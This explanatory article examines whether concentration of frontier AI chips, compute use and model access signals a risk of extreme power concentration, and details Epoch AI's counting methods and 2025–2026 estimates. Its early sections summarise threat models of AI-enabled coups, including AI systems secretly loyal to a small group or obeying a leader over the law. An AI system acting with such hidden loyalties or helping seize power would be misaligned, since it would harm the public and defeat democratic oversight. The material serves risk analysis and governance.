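# Concentration of frontier AI compute, capability and model access as a political warning sign

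## Why watch who holds AI compute and models?

A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build frontier artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the most capable general-purpose AI of its time. These companies and a few large data-centre owners also hold most of the specialised chips that such systems run on. In economic terms, this is a concentrated market. Some AI governance researchers also treat it as a possible political warning sign, a condition that could come before a small group gains lasting control over everyone else. Others doubt that anyone can infer political power from a share of the world's chips. Both positions depend on how AI systems are built and who can deny others access to them.

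### From chips to users

The basic resource is compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Their owners install them in data centres, which are large collections of networked servers.

A training run is the computation that produces a model. The developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main phase of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. This expense is a large part of why so few companies compete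 at the frontier.

Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests or do work, also takes compute. It has taken more since developers began building "reasoning" systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The number of chips a company can spare for inference limits how much work its AI can do at one time, so a company short of chips may have an excellent model but be able to run only a few copies.

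AI reaches users through a chain of chip makers, data centres and developers, and whoever controls one link can refuse to supply the next. A chip maker can decline to sell, or a government can forbid the sale. A data centre owner can rent out capacity or keep it. Some developers train on their own compute, as Bengio and colleagues note, while others depend on outside providers. A frontier developer, a company that builds models at or near the highest current capability, can release a model to the public, sell it to chosen customers or reserve it for its own staff. If it offers the model only over the internet, it can also cut off a user later. It gives up that option when it publishes the weights, because anyone with enough chips can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission.

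### How control of AI could become power over people

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt a formula from the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". People have often resisted power by refusing to work for it. Large undertakings need many workers. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Whoever leads such an enterprise has to convince those people that the work is good, or at least tolerable. The problem is worse for coup plotters. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the AI that companies use internally, observes that a traditional coup takes many conspirators. Any one of them can talk, stall or change sides. *Preparing for the Intelligence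 Explosion* (2025) contrasts today's dictators, who still rely on other people, with the possibility that one country, one company or one person could end up with almost all global power.

Capable AI could gradually remove this check. As AI systems take over work that once needed many cooperating people, such as writing software, analysing intelligence, running a ministry and eventually operating weapons, the person who directs those systems needs fewer allies. A clerk or soldier might have refused an order, but replacing them with AI removes that possibility unless developers have built some equivalent into the system. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), makes the comparison with soldiers who refuse illegal orders and says a superintelligent system would need to follow moral or constitutional principles that override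 its operators' instructions. People who lose their jobs to AI also lose a means of protest because, as Hadshar argues, strikes are ineffective once nobody needs the strikers.

Exclusive access to advanced AI could help a small group seize power, according to a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation. AI skilled in strategy, persuasion, weapons development or hacking would be directly useful to someone attempting this. If political parties, ministries, newspapers and rival companies have equally good AI, they can use it to defend the constitution, for example by spotting a plot or securing their networks. But if only a few people have such AI, because their project is far ahead or because they keep their best model to themselves, the defenders have nothing comparable. The advantage might not need to last long.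 As Hadshar notes, a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading other forces to stay out of it, and they had no technological edge.

The same report names two further dangers: AI systems that obey one leader instead of the law, and AI systems secretly loyal to a person or small group. Counting chips would not reveal either. But a wide lead in capability would make secret loyalties harder to detect, because outsiders would have to inspect a system more sophisticated than any of their own.

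Exclusive access to AI matters less as a warning sign if equal access would not protect people either. Stead and Hobbs describe two ways equal access might fail to do so. AI could favour aggressors over defenders even when both sides have it. A developer could also sell its systems to everyone, capture almost all of the economic benefit and still become dominant.

### When power concentration counts as extreme

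Stead and Hobbs reserve the phrase "extreme AI-driven power concentration" for an outcome with three components:

- Acquisition: AI enables a single actor or a small group to gain great economic, political, military or ideological power.
- Disempowerment: the group uses that power to disempower a majority of people severely.
- Entrenchment: the new order reinforces itself, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

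Compute and models matter mainly for acquisition. One route is through hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI compute. Another route is through software. A company or country may build a lead gradually, or suddenly if its AI begins to improve itself. Someone may also gain a lead instantly by hacking another party's systems or commandeering them by law or force.

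The other two components require events that would not show up in an inventory of chips. Heads of state have had to keep generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials on their side, and company heads have had to satisfy boards. Entrenchment becomes possible when loyal AI makes those people dispensable, when ordinary people lose the leverage their labour gave them, or when a society can no longer function without one supplier's systems.

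Qureshi's summary of an interview with Hadshar uses a looser definition of extreme power concentration, in which a small group of elites gains de facto control over global political and economic decisions. This definition doesn't require the control to be permanent, though Hadshar expects it to be hard to undo. It also doesn't require anyone to plan it, and Hadshar argues that slow changes could be as dangerous as a coup. Hadshar's example is taxation. Governments now have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and productive, because citizens pay the taxes, and that reason would weaken if a few AI companies supplied most of the revenue. The world is a long way from this, since by Hadshar's figures no company today earns as much as 1% of global output.

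### What a warning sign is

Intelligence services have thought about warning for much longer than anyone in AI. In *Anticipating Surprise*, a textbook based on her career in American warning intelligence, Grabo (2002) distinguishes an indicator from an indication. An indicator is a step that analysts think an adversary should or may take before attacking, so they put it on a watch list. An indication is information that the step is under way. "One company controls most frontier compute" could be an indicator on such a list, and a merger that moved a company towards that position would be an indication.

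A warning sign is something observable that tends to come before a harm, but it is not the harm itself. A high share may be a false alarm, since many industries have two or three dominant suppliers that do not seek political control. The sign can also miss a real threat, because a group that steals or commandeers an AI system gains its abilities at once, without anyone's share rising first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts either has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The paper does not treat wide diffusion as automatically safe either, since it is an open question whether anyone can monitor powerful capabilities in many hands.

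The case for watching concentration of AI compute rests on the causal argument, because nobody has yet used AI to take lasting control of a country and there are no past cases to show how often such concentration precedes one. Military planners disagree even about the signs of war, which has happened often enough to study. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, a US Army War College publication, recounts a meeting at which planners each described what they considered an unmistakable indicator of coming conflict. The others objected to every description, and after more than 90 minutes the officers disagreed more than before.

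*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) describes a way to map such arguments, though it was designed for technical progress. Experts list the milestones on the way to some event and draw arrows from each milestone to those it makes possible. The early warning signs, or "canaries", are the milestones that make many others possible or that form a bottleneck. A similar map for power would start with chips and lead to capable models, then to large projects that need few human helpers, then to a small group that alone can run such projects, and finally to courts, armies and voters failing to stop that group. Compute is near the start of this map and makes many of the later steps possible, but a lot would still have to go wrong after it.

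Cremer and Whittlestone favour a low threshold for raising the alarm because they would rather spend a little too much on false positives than miss a major change. This is sensible for monitoring, which costs little, but it is a weaker argument for breaking up a company or seizing its data centres, where acting on a false alarm does damage.

Their method also assumes some delay between the sign and the event, which compute shares may not provide. Hadshar's profile contains a fictional scenario in which a company's AI learns to do AI research in 2029, rivals follow within months, and Washington puts all American AI development under one secretive council. An observer who watched only compute shares would become alarmed three years too late, in 2032, when a merger threatens to put 60% of the country's AI compute under one owner. By then the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers,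 and the president tries to block the merger but fails.

One practical merit of compute is that people can count it. Jan Goldman, who edited Grabo's book, recalls that Cold War analysts found it somewhat easier to get data on Warsaw Pact tanks and aircraft than to learn what Communist leaders intended. Counting chips likewise gives some idea of what their holder could do, but doesn't show what the holder wants.

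Warning methods of this kind are already used for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies the distinction between indicators and indications to a different danger, AI systems escaping their operators' control. It grades the evidence from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, a fundamental breakdown of control. There is no agreed scale for concentration. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes building a compound measure, on the grounds that no existing index or set of indicators is designed to track shifts in power among the actors who shape AI.

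### Four quantities that can come apart

Without such an index, an observer has to look at four things separately. Ownership of compute shows who could refuse chips to others. Use of compute shows whose models and whose work the chips are running. Access to models covers who may use the strongest systems, on what terms, and any gap between the model a developer uses itself and the best one outsiders can get. The capability lead is how far one developer's or country's best model is ahead of its nearest rival's, measured in benchmark points or months.

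Control of AI compute, capability and model access can diverge widely. For example, a hypothetical country has 100 units of AI compute and three companies. Alder owns most of the chips but has never built a good model, and it rents 45 units to Birch. Birch has the best model in the country but keeps it for its own staff and sells an older one. Cedar owns the compute it uses and sells its best model.

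| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute owned | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| Compute used | 15 | 50 | 35 |
| Best internal model | 12 months behind Birch's | the leader | 4 months behind Birch's |
| Best model on sale | the same one | 8 months behind its internal one | the same one |

Alder owns far more compute than the others, but its model is a year out of date, so it is a poor fit for the danger that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Birch fits better because it has the strongest model, has half of the compute to run it on, and doesn't give outsiders access. But Birch rents its compute from Alder, and its position is fragile if Alder can end the lease at short notice. If the lease runs for fifteen years with no way out, Alder's 60 units are mainly a source of rent.

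Now suppose Cedar stops selling its newest model and leaves only a ten-month-old one on the market. The best model available to the public is then Birch's older one, which puts the public eight months behind Birch's staff instead of four. Each company still has the same chips and the same position relative to the others.

Or suppose Birch publishes the weights of its best model. It loses its lead over Cedar the same day. This is a strong counter-indicator, meaning evidence that capability is spreading and that a warning based on concentration is therefore weaker. A local newspaper could download the model as easily as Cedar could, but it would have to run the model on whatever chips it could afford, while Cedar could use 35 units.

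## Who counts the chips, data centres and models?

Few companies publish how many AI chips they make, own or use. Most public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates them from company accounts, analysts' reports, customs records and satellite images. Many other charts reuse its data. For example, the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's list of computing clusters to chart AI capacity, and Visuals for Humans used it for *Compute Power by Geography*, a set of maps on a data website. Two charts that agree may therefore rely on the same source and repeat its mistakes.

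Epoch AI publishes several datasets that each count something different. The update dates for Chip Sales and Chip Imports come from Epoch AI's *AI chips* page.

| Dataset | What it counts | Main inputs | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Sales | Chips sold, by designer | Revenue, prices, company disclosures | Updated 24 November 2026 |
| Chip Owners | Chips held by each large company, and by China as a group | Chip Sales, filings, analysts' estimates | Launched 6 April 2026 with figures for the end of 2025 |
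| Chip Users | Compute used by five frontier developers | Power disclosures, cloud spending, filings | Launched 9 September 2026 with figures for the end of 2025 |
| Chip Imports | Compute by the country it ends up in | Customs records, domestic production | Updated 12 November 2026 |
| AI Data Centers | Capacity of individual large sites | Satellite images, company statements | Estimates for mid-2026 |
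| GPU Clusters | Individual clusters and supercomputers | Public reports | Clusters up to 2025 |
| Notable models | Models, with training compute where available | Developers' papers and estimates | Models up to at least August 2026 |

### Converting different chips into H100s

Companies use many kinds of chip, so Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 can perform 1,299 trillion, so it counts as 0.66 H100e, while a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. For chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit speed instead.

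This conversion measures only a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed. A chip that runs a large model also has to fetch data from memory and exchange it with other chips, and it may spend much of its time waiting. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. IFP, an American think tank, points out that the H200 is better at inference, yet both chips count as one H100e. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, applied the index to chip sales and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown only 2.6-fold.

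H100e is good enough for comparing the rough size of two fleets, but it is a poor guide to how many AI workers each fleet could run, especially when the fleets use different chips. This is a real weakness for anyone worried about concentrated power. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a university benchmark for AI hardware, avoids a single ranking because the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest.

### From chip sales to chip owners

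Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). No company reports such a total, so Epoch AI adds it up designer by designer.

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has shipped from the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware. It splits the revenue between chip models using remarks from earnings calls, then divides each share by an estimated price per chip. The estimates can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Epoch AI has not fully explained why its Blackwell estimate is about 15% below Huang's figure.

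Counting Google's TPUs takes more guesswork because Google doesn't disclose how many it has. It buys them from Broadcom, which reported about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Epoch AI attributes roughly 65% of that, or about $13 billion, to custom processors, and assumes that Google paid about 90% of this, or around $12 billion. It then estimates a price per chip from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. Its median estimate for the TPUv7 is $12,000, but one semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000. At the lower price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

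The largest known error was Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon disclosed 1.4 million. Epoch AI had started from two data centres, guessed what share of the AI developer Anthropic's Trainium2 chips they held, and then guessed Anthropic's share of Amazon's total. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' figures, which vary widely. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's main AI chips and the brokerage Bernstein projected 700,000. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China.

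Epoch AI also checks its chip counts for mistakes. Its *AI chip components documentation* describes calculating the memory, packaging and silicon wafers those chips would have required and comparing them with estimates of what suppliers produced.

The next step is to assign the chips to owners. Epoch AI does this using company disclosures, capital spending and analysts' estimates, as *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) explains. Epoch AI uses "owner" loosely, and may credit a technology company with all of the chips in a data centre that it owns jointly with investors. If OpenAI rents chips from Microsoft, Microsoft counts as the owner. A large "Other" category includes national laboratories and "neoclouds", the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, probably had more compute than Elon Musk's xAI at the end of 2025, but only xAI has its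 own entry.

These are counts of chips sold, and many of them may not be running yet. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which might be a company that assembles servers. Installation can take months more. When a fleet is growing fast, this delay can mean that a large share of its chips are not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that only 69% of Google's AI compute was in operation at the end of 2025.

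The uncertainty ranges for different companies all include doubt about how many chips Nvidia sold in total. An error in that total would move the companies' estimates in the same direction, so two companies' ranges can overlap even if the smaller one has no chance of being the larger.

### How 1.9 gigawatts becomes 1.74 million H100s

OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have directly disclosed its compute over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It reported its compute as electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure into chips.

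Epoch AI first has to decide what OpenAI meant by 1.9 GW. OpenAI seems to have rounded to the nearest tenth, so the true value could be 50 megawatts (MW) higher or lower. A bigger problem is that "power" might mean the draw of the computing equipment alone or of the whole site, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it means the equipment alone. If it means the whole site, the equipment's power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7 and OpenAI would have had just over a million H100e, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low. Epoch AI also allows for a small error in OpenAI's figure, which it thinks is more likely to be too low than too high. The result is a median of 1,950 MW, with a 90% interval from 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

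Epoch AI then has to work out which chips used that power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling. An H100 takes about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so one megawatt runs about 690 of them. A Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 system takes about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so one megawatt gives about 1,210 H100e.

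The proportions in 2025 are particularly important because OpenAI added 1.3 of its 1.9 GW that year, as Nvidia was moving from Hopper to Blackwell. They depend on how long chips take to start working after Nvidia sells them, which Epoch AI assumes is between half a quarter and two quarters. If the delay were longer, the chips running in December would have been sold earlier in the year, when Nvidia was selling fewer Blackwells, and the same power would provide less compute.

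With all of this included, the median estimate is 1.74 million H100e, or about 890 per megawatt. The 90% interval is 1.25 to 2.19 million.

Epoch AI checked the result with a second method, based on spending. According to news reports, OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these totals to estimate OpenAI's annual rate of spending at the end of 2025, then divides that rate by the price of renting an H100 for a year. Its estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2024 uses a spending rate of about $3.58 billion a year and a price of about $1.95 an hour for each H100e. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, each H100e would cost about $17,000, so Anthropic had roughly 209,000 of them.

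For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the spending method gives 1.64 million H100e, with an interval from 1.14 to 2.41 million. Its median is only 6% away from the power method's, which is fairly good evidence because one method starts from dollars and the other from megawatts. They agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its power directly.

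What counts as OpenAI's compute is unclear from either number. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and the 1.9 GW figure probably excludes the compute used for this. Including it could raise the figure by up to about 25%, though OpenAI may not be able to move those chips to other work.

### The other frontier developers

Epoch AI has weaker evidence on Anthropic. Its main source for 2025 is a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute. Anthropic may have used cheaper chips or added most of its capacity late in the year.

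For Google and Meta, the difficulty is working out how compute is divided within the company. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, shares chips with search, advertising and cloud customers. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business, although it is unclear whether it measured this in power, money or chips. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% of the whole. Google has 3.42 million H100e in operation, so DeepMind's share would be 1.58 million. The interval runs from 1.01 to 2.55 million, and Epoch AI says that the split involves significant guesswork.

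Meta uses much of its compute to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI assumes that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds frontier models, gets between 33% and 80% of Meta's compute. It calls this range "vibe-sy" and bases it partly on off-hand remarks on a podcast. A company like Google or Meta could move many chips from advertising to frontier AI without outsiders noticing.

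Epoch AI knows more about SpaceXAI, the former xAI, because its parent SpaceX is now a listed company and has disclosed details of its two large sites near Memphis. The estimates for SpaceXAI still differ slightly, with 615,000 H100e in the launch announcement and 635,000 in the documentation.

### What company accounts can reveal

Companies write their accounts for investors, so the useful facts about compute are often indirect. Nvidia says in its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. The company is almost certainly OpenAI, which describes itself in those words, but Nvidia gives no figure.

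Company accounts can sometimes set an upper limit on what a customer spent on compute. CoreWeave reported revenue of about $2 billion for the first quarter of 2026, with 45% from one customer, 20% from another and no more than 10% from anyone else. Epoch AI is nearly sure that the two largest customers were Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, which had signed a $14.2 billion deal with CoreWeave, can therefore have paid at most $200 million that quarter, so most of the promised capacity was not yet running. Headlines about enormous compute deals describe spending over many years and give little indication of who has working chips today.

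Other accounting categories are too broad to be much use. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.76 billion in 2025 on "Alphabet-level activities", which are mostly AI research but also include philanthropy, human resources and legal costs.

Market trackers have a similar limitation. Synergy Research Group, a market research company, ranks cloud providers by revenue, which includes sales of ordinary data storage and web hosting but leaves out compute that a company uses itself. Meta has no cloud division, so it would barely register in this ranking despite owning one of the world's largest fleets of AI chips.

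### Counting buildings and clusters

Another approach is to estimate the capacity of individual data centres from satellite images and company statements, as Epoch AI does. It generally gives an 80% chance that the true value is within a factor of 1.5 of its estimate. The method is good for tracking a site's growth. For example, the images suggested that Colossus 2, one of SpaceX's sites near Memphis, still had only its first 110,000 chips in January 2026. But the dataset covers a minority of the world's AI compute, so it isn't enough on its own to calculate a company's or country's share.

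The same problem affected an earlier, much-cited list of 500 systems that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They estimated that these systems made up only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Epoch AI's GPU Clusters dataset grew out of that work. Visuals for Humans counts 786 clusters in it, of which 482 have both a confirmed location and a performance figure. Any national share calculated from this dataset covers only clusters that someone has noticed and written about. The Federal Reserve treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

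For most purposes the newer explorers have replaced the list. Chip Sales and Chip Owners start from all the chips that the main designers sold, so they don't depend on finding each building. Epoch AI now tracks location with Chip Imports. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that by this measure 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The old cluster data gave 77.6% and 10.8%. The two methods use quite different evidence, so their similar results offer some reassurance that the cluster sample was not badly skewed between the two countries.

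### Chips in unexpected places

Counts by location and by ownership can differ greatly. American companies build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies rent compute outside China, which American rules generally allow. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found the same difference across the wider industry. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the positions they recorded in the AI supply chain, but activity on Swiss territory accounts for only one. They caution that neither headquarters nor local activity proves that a government has control.

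Smuggling makes chips harder to count. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but restricted Nvidia chips probably still arrive. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traced several probable routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared the two countries' trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

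*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in those two years. Epoch AI's own estimate of smuggled chips is somewhat higher than those of other researchers but within their margins of error. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of its main ownership figures, though users can include them. Its other figures imply a world total of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, with Chinese companies officially owning about a million. If each of the 450,000 smuggled chips was about as fast as an H100, they would add nearly half to China's holdings but only around two percentage points to its share of the world total. Regulators may eventually get better evidence from chips that can prove where they are, an idea that CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses.

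Secret government and military clusters are even harder to track. If Nvidia sold the chips, the world total probably includes them, most likely under "Other", but nothing would identify the real user. A search for buildings or press reports could miss the clusters completely. This gap matters for a warning system because a state that wanted to use AI to seize or keep power would have good reason to hide its compute.

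### Counting models, usage and deals

Epoch AI's model database records how much compute developers used to train each notable model. When a developer publishes the details, anyone can estimate the compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, then by six. Meta said its Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

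Most leading companies no longer publish either number. A contributor to the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. The gaps are therefore worst for the models that matter most here. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the database's training compute by country and warns that the totals describe the selected models, not a country's whole AI effort. Training runs are also only part of a developer's work. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not the final runs that produced its models.

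Usage data have a different bias. OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one account, publishes how many tokens each model handles. These figures cover only traffic through OpenRouter, so they exclude people using ChatGPT and businesses that buy directly from the company that made the model. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models easily, so its rankings may exaggerate how competitive the wider market is.

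*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) instead counts relationships in which one organisation supplies, funds, owns or regulates another. The researchers began with 36 large model providers and searched Google for news of each one's deals, month by month from November 2022. They then used a language model to extract relationships from the results. The dataset has over 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations, of which 4,520 remain after the researchers remove those that appear fewer than three times and apply other filters.

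The researchers searched in English, from San Francisco, and couldn't read most paywalled articles. A Chinese chip supplier with no English press coverage could easily be absent, while a firm like OpenAI appears repeatedly. When the researchers checked 50 random entries by hand, 45 were correct in every field they examined. They could no longer check the sources for four of the others, and the last listed a completed deal as a proposal. So the relationships in the dataset are mostly real, but this check can't measure how many are missing.

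The dataset can also include outdated deals, because each entry describes a relationship as it stood when the article appeared. It lists both Microsoft's "exclusive access" to OpenAI's technology and OpenAI's distribution of its models through Google Cloud. Someone who counted every link as still active would overstate Microsoft's current hold over OpenAI.

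## Who owns the compute, who uses it and who controls it?

Five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from 63% in early 2024. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the strongest models, owned almost none of the chips they used. A list of owners therefore differs from a list of users, and neither shows who could shut down a set of chips or reassign them.

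### The owners

Google owned the most AI compute, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI attributes this to Google's own TPUs, which made up about three quarters of its fleet. Google depends less on Nvidia than its competitors do, which probably makes its position more secure than its share alone would. Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world total, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together owned a little over a third.

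These estimates don't fit Stead and Hobbs's statement that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI compute. Subtracting Meta's tenth from 71% leaves about 61% for those three companies and Oracle combined. The three do have some influence over chips they don't own. Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers.

The other 29% belongs to neoclouds, Chinese companies, SpaceX, national laboratories and businesses that buy chips for their own use. Around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 were for what it calls "sovereign AI", meaning computing projects supported by governments outside the United States. Epoch AI finds that companies appear to own most of these projects, so governments own less than the term might suggest. "China" in Epoch AI's ownership data likewise means companies based in mainland China, not the Chinese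 government.

### The users

Epoch AI estimates how much compute five frontier developers were using in December 2025. Each figure in the share column below is the developer's median estimate divided by 16 million H100e, a rough estimate of all the AI compute in operation at the time.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of operating compute | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
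| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% | xAI, now part of SpaceX |

OpenAI's estimated compute lead over Google DeepMind may not be real, because their intervals overlap heavily. Epoch AI is more confident that Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI and that SpaceXAI was fifth.

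Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers together probably have less than half of operating AI compute. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running, and the median estimates for the five developers add up to 38% of that. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were running and the five had about half, although a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta.

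The rest of the world's AI compute is used to recommend videos, choose advertisements, run open-weight models, serve smaller developers and train models for biology or robotics.

Epoch AI has no comparable table for 2026, but its documentation shows that the 2025 figures are out of date. Anthropic rented a data centre of about 280,000 H100e from SpaceX in May 2026, and Amazon added around 200,000 H100e in the first half of the year to an Indiana campus it built for Anthropic. Those two additions alone would take Anthropic from 1.19 million to about 1.67 million H100e. Anthropic also reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as in the whole of 2025. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 total. The order of the five developers may have changed since December 2025.

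### Colossus 1, a data centre with several masters

Operational control is the practical ability to decide what a set of chips runs, or to stop them running, regardless of who legally owns them. Several parties can share this control. Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic rented from SpaceX, is a good example because both companies have had to describe their agreement to investors.

xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, to train its Grok models. The first 100,000 chips were running by September 2024, and by the end of 2025 the site had about 230,000. SpaceX later acquired xAI. In May 2026 Anthropic, a direct competitor, rented the entire site. SpaceX could spare it because xAI had moved its training to the newer Colossus 2. There may have been a technical reason as well. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble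 with communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres.

SpaceX legally owns the chips. It can sell them, borrow against them or rent them out, but it does not choose what they run while a tenant is using them.

Outside investors sometimes have a claim on a data centre too. A technology company can set up a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, that raises money from investors, buys the chips and leases them to the technology company. Or the technology company can own the data centre itself and pledge it as collateral for a loan. Epoch AI notes that outsiders jointly own some of xAI's data centres, though it doesn't identify Colossus 1 as one of them. Such investors normally have no say in what the chips compute. If the borrower stops paying, they may be able to take the chips and lease them to someone else, but that is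 slow, and they would have good reason to keep any tenant who pays the rent.

SpaceX provides Colossus 1 to Anthropic as a cloud service, so SpaceX staff presumably still run the building and could disconnect its power or network in minutes. The contract makes this expensive but not physically impossible.

Anthropic decides what the chips do from day to day. It immediately used the new capacity to raise usage limits for customers of its Claude models, and could presumably have used it for research instead.

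### How long can the tenant stay?

The companies have changed the length of Anthropic's lease, or described it differently, several times. SpaceX disclosed in May 2026 that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) based its total on the full three years, but also reported that either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice. About a week later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called the agreement a 180-day lease. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and "might need it back at some point", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

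*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the terms SpaceX published in June, either side could give notice to end the three-year deal after three months, so it could have ended by early November. Anthropic's October filing described a larger and firmer arrangement. Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither company can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another. The notice period is 90 days, so the earliest SpaceX could recover any of the chips by giving notice is about April 2027.

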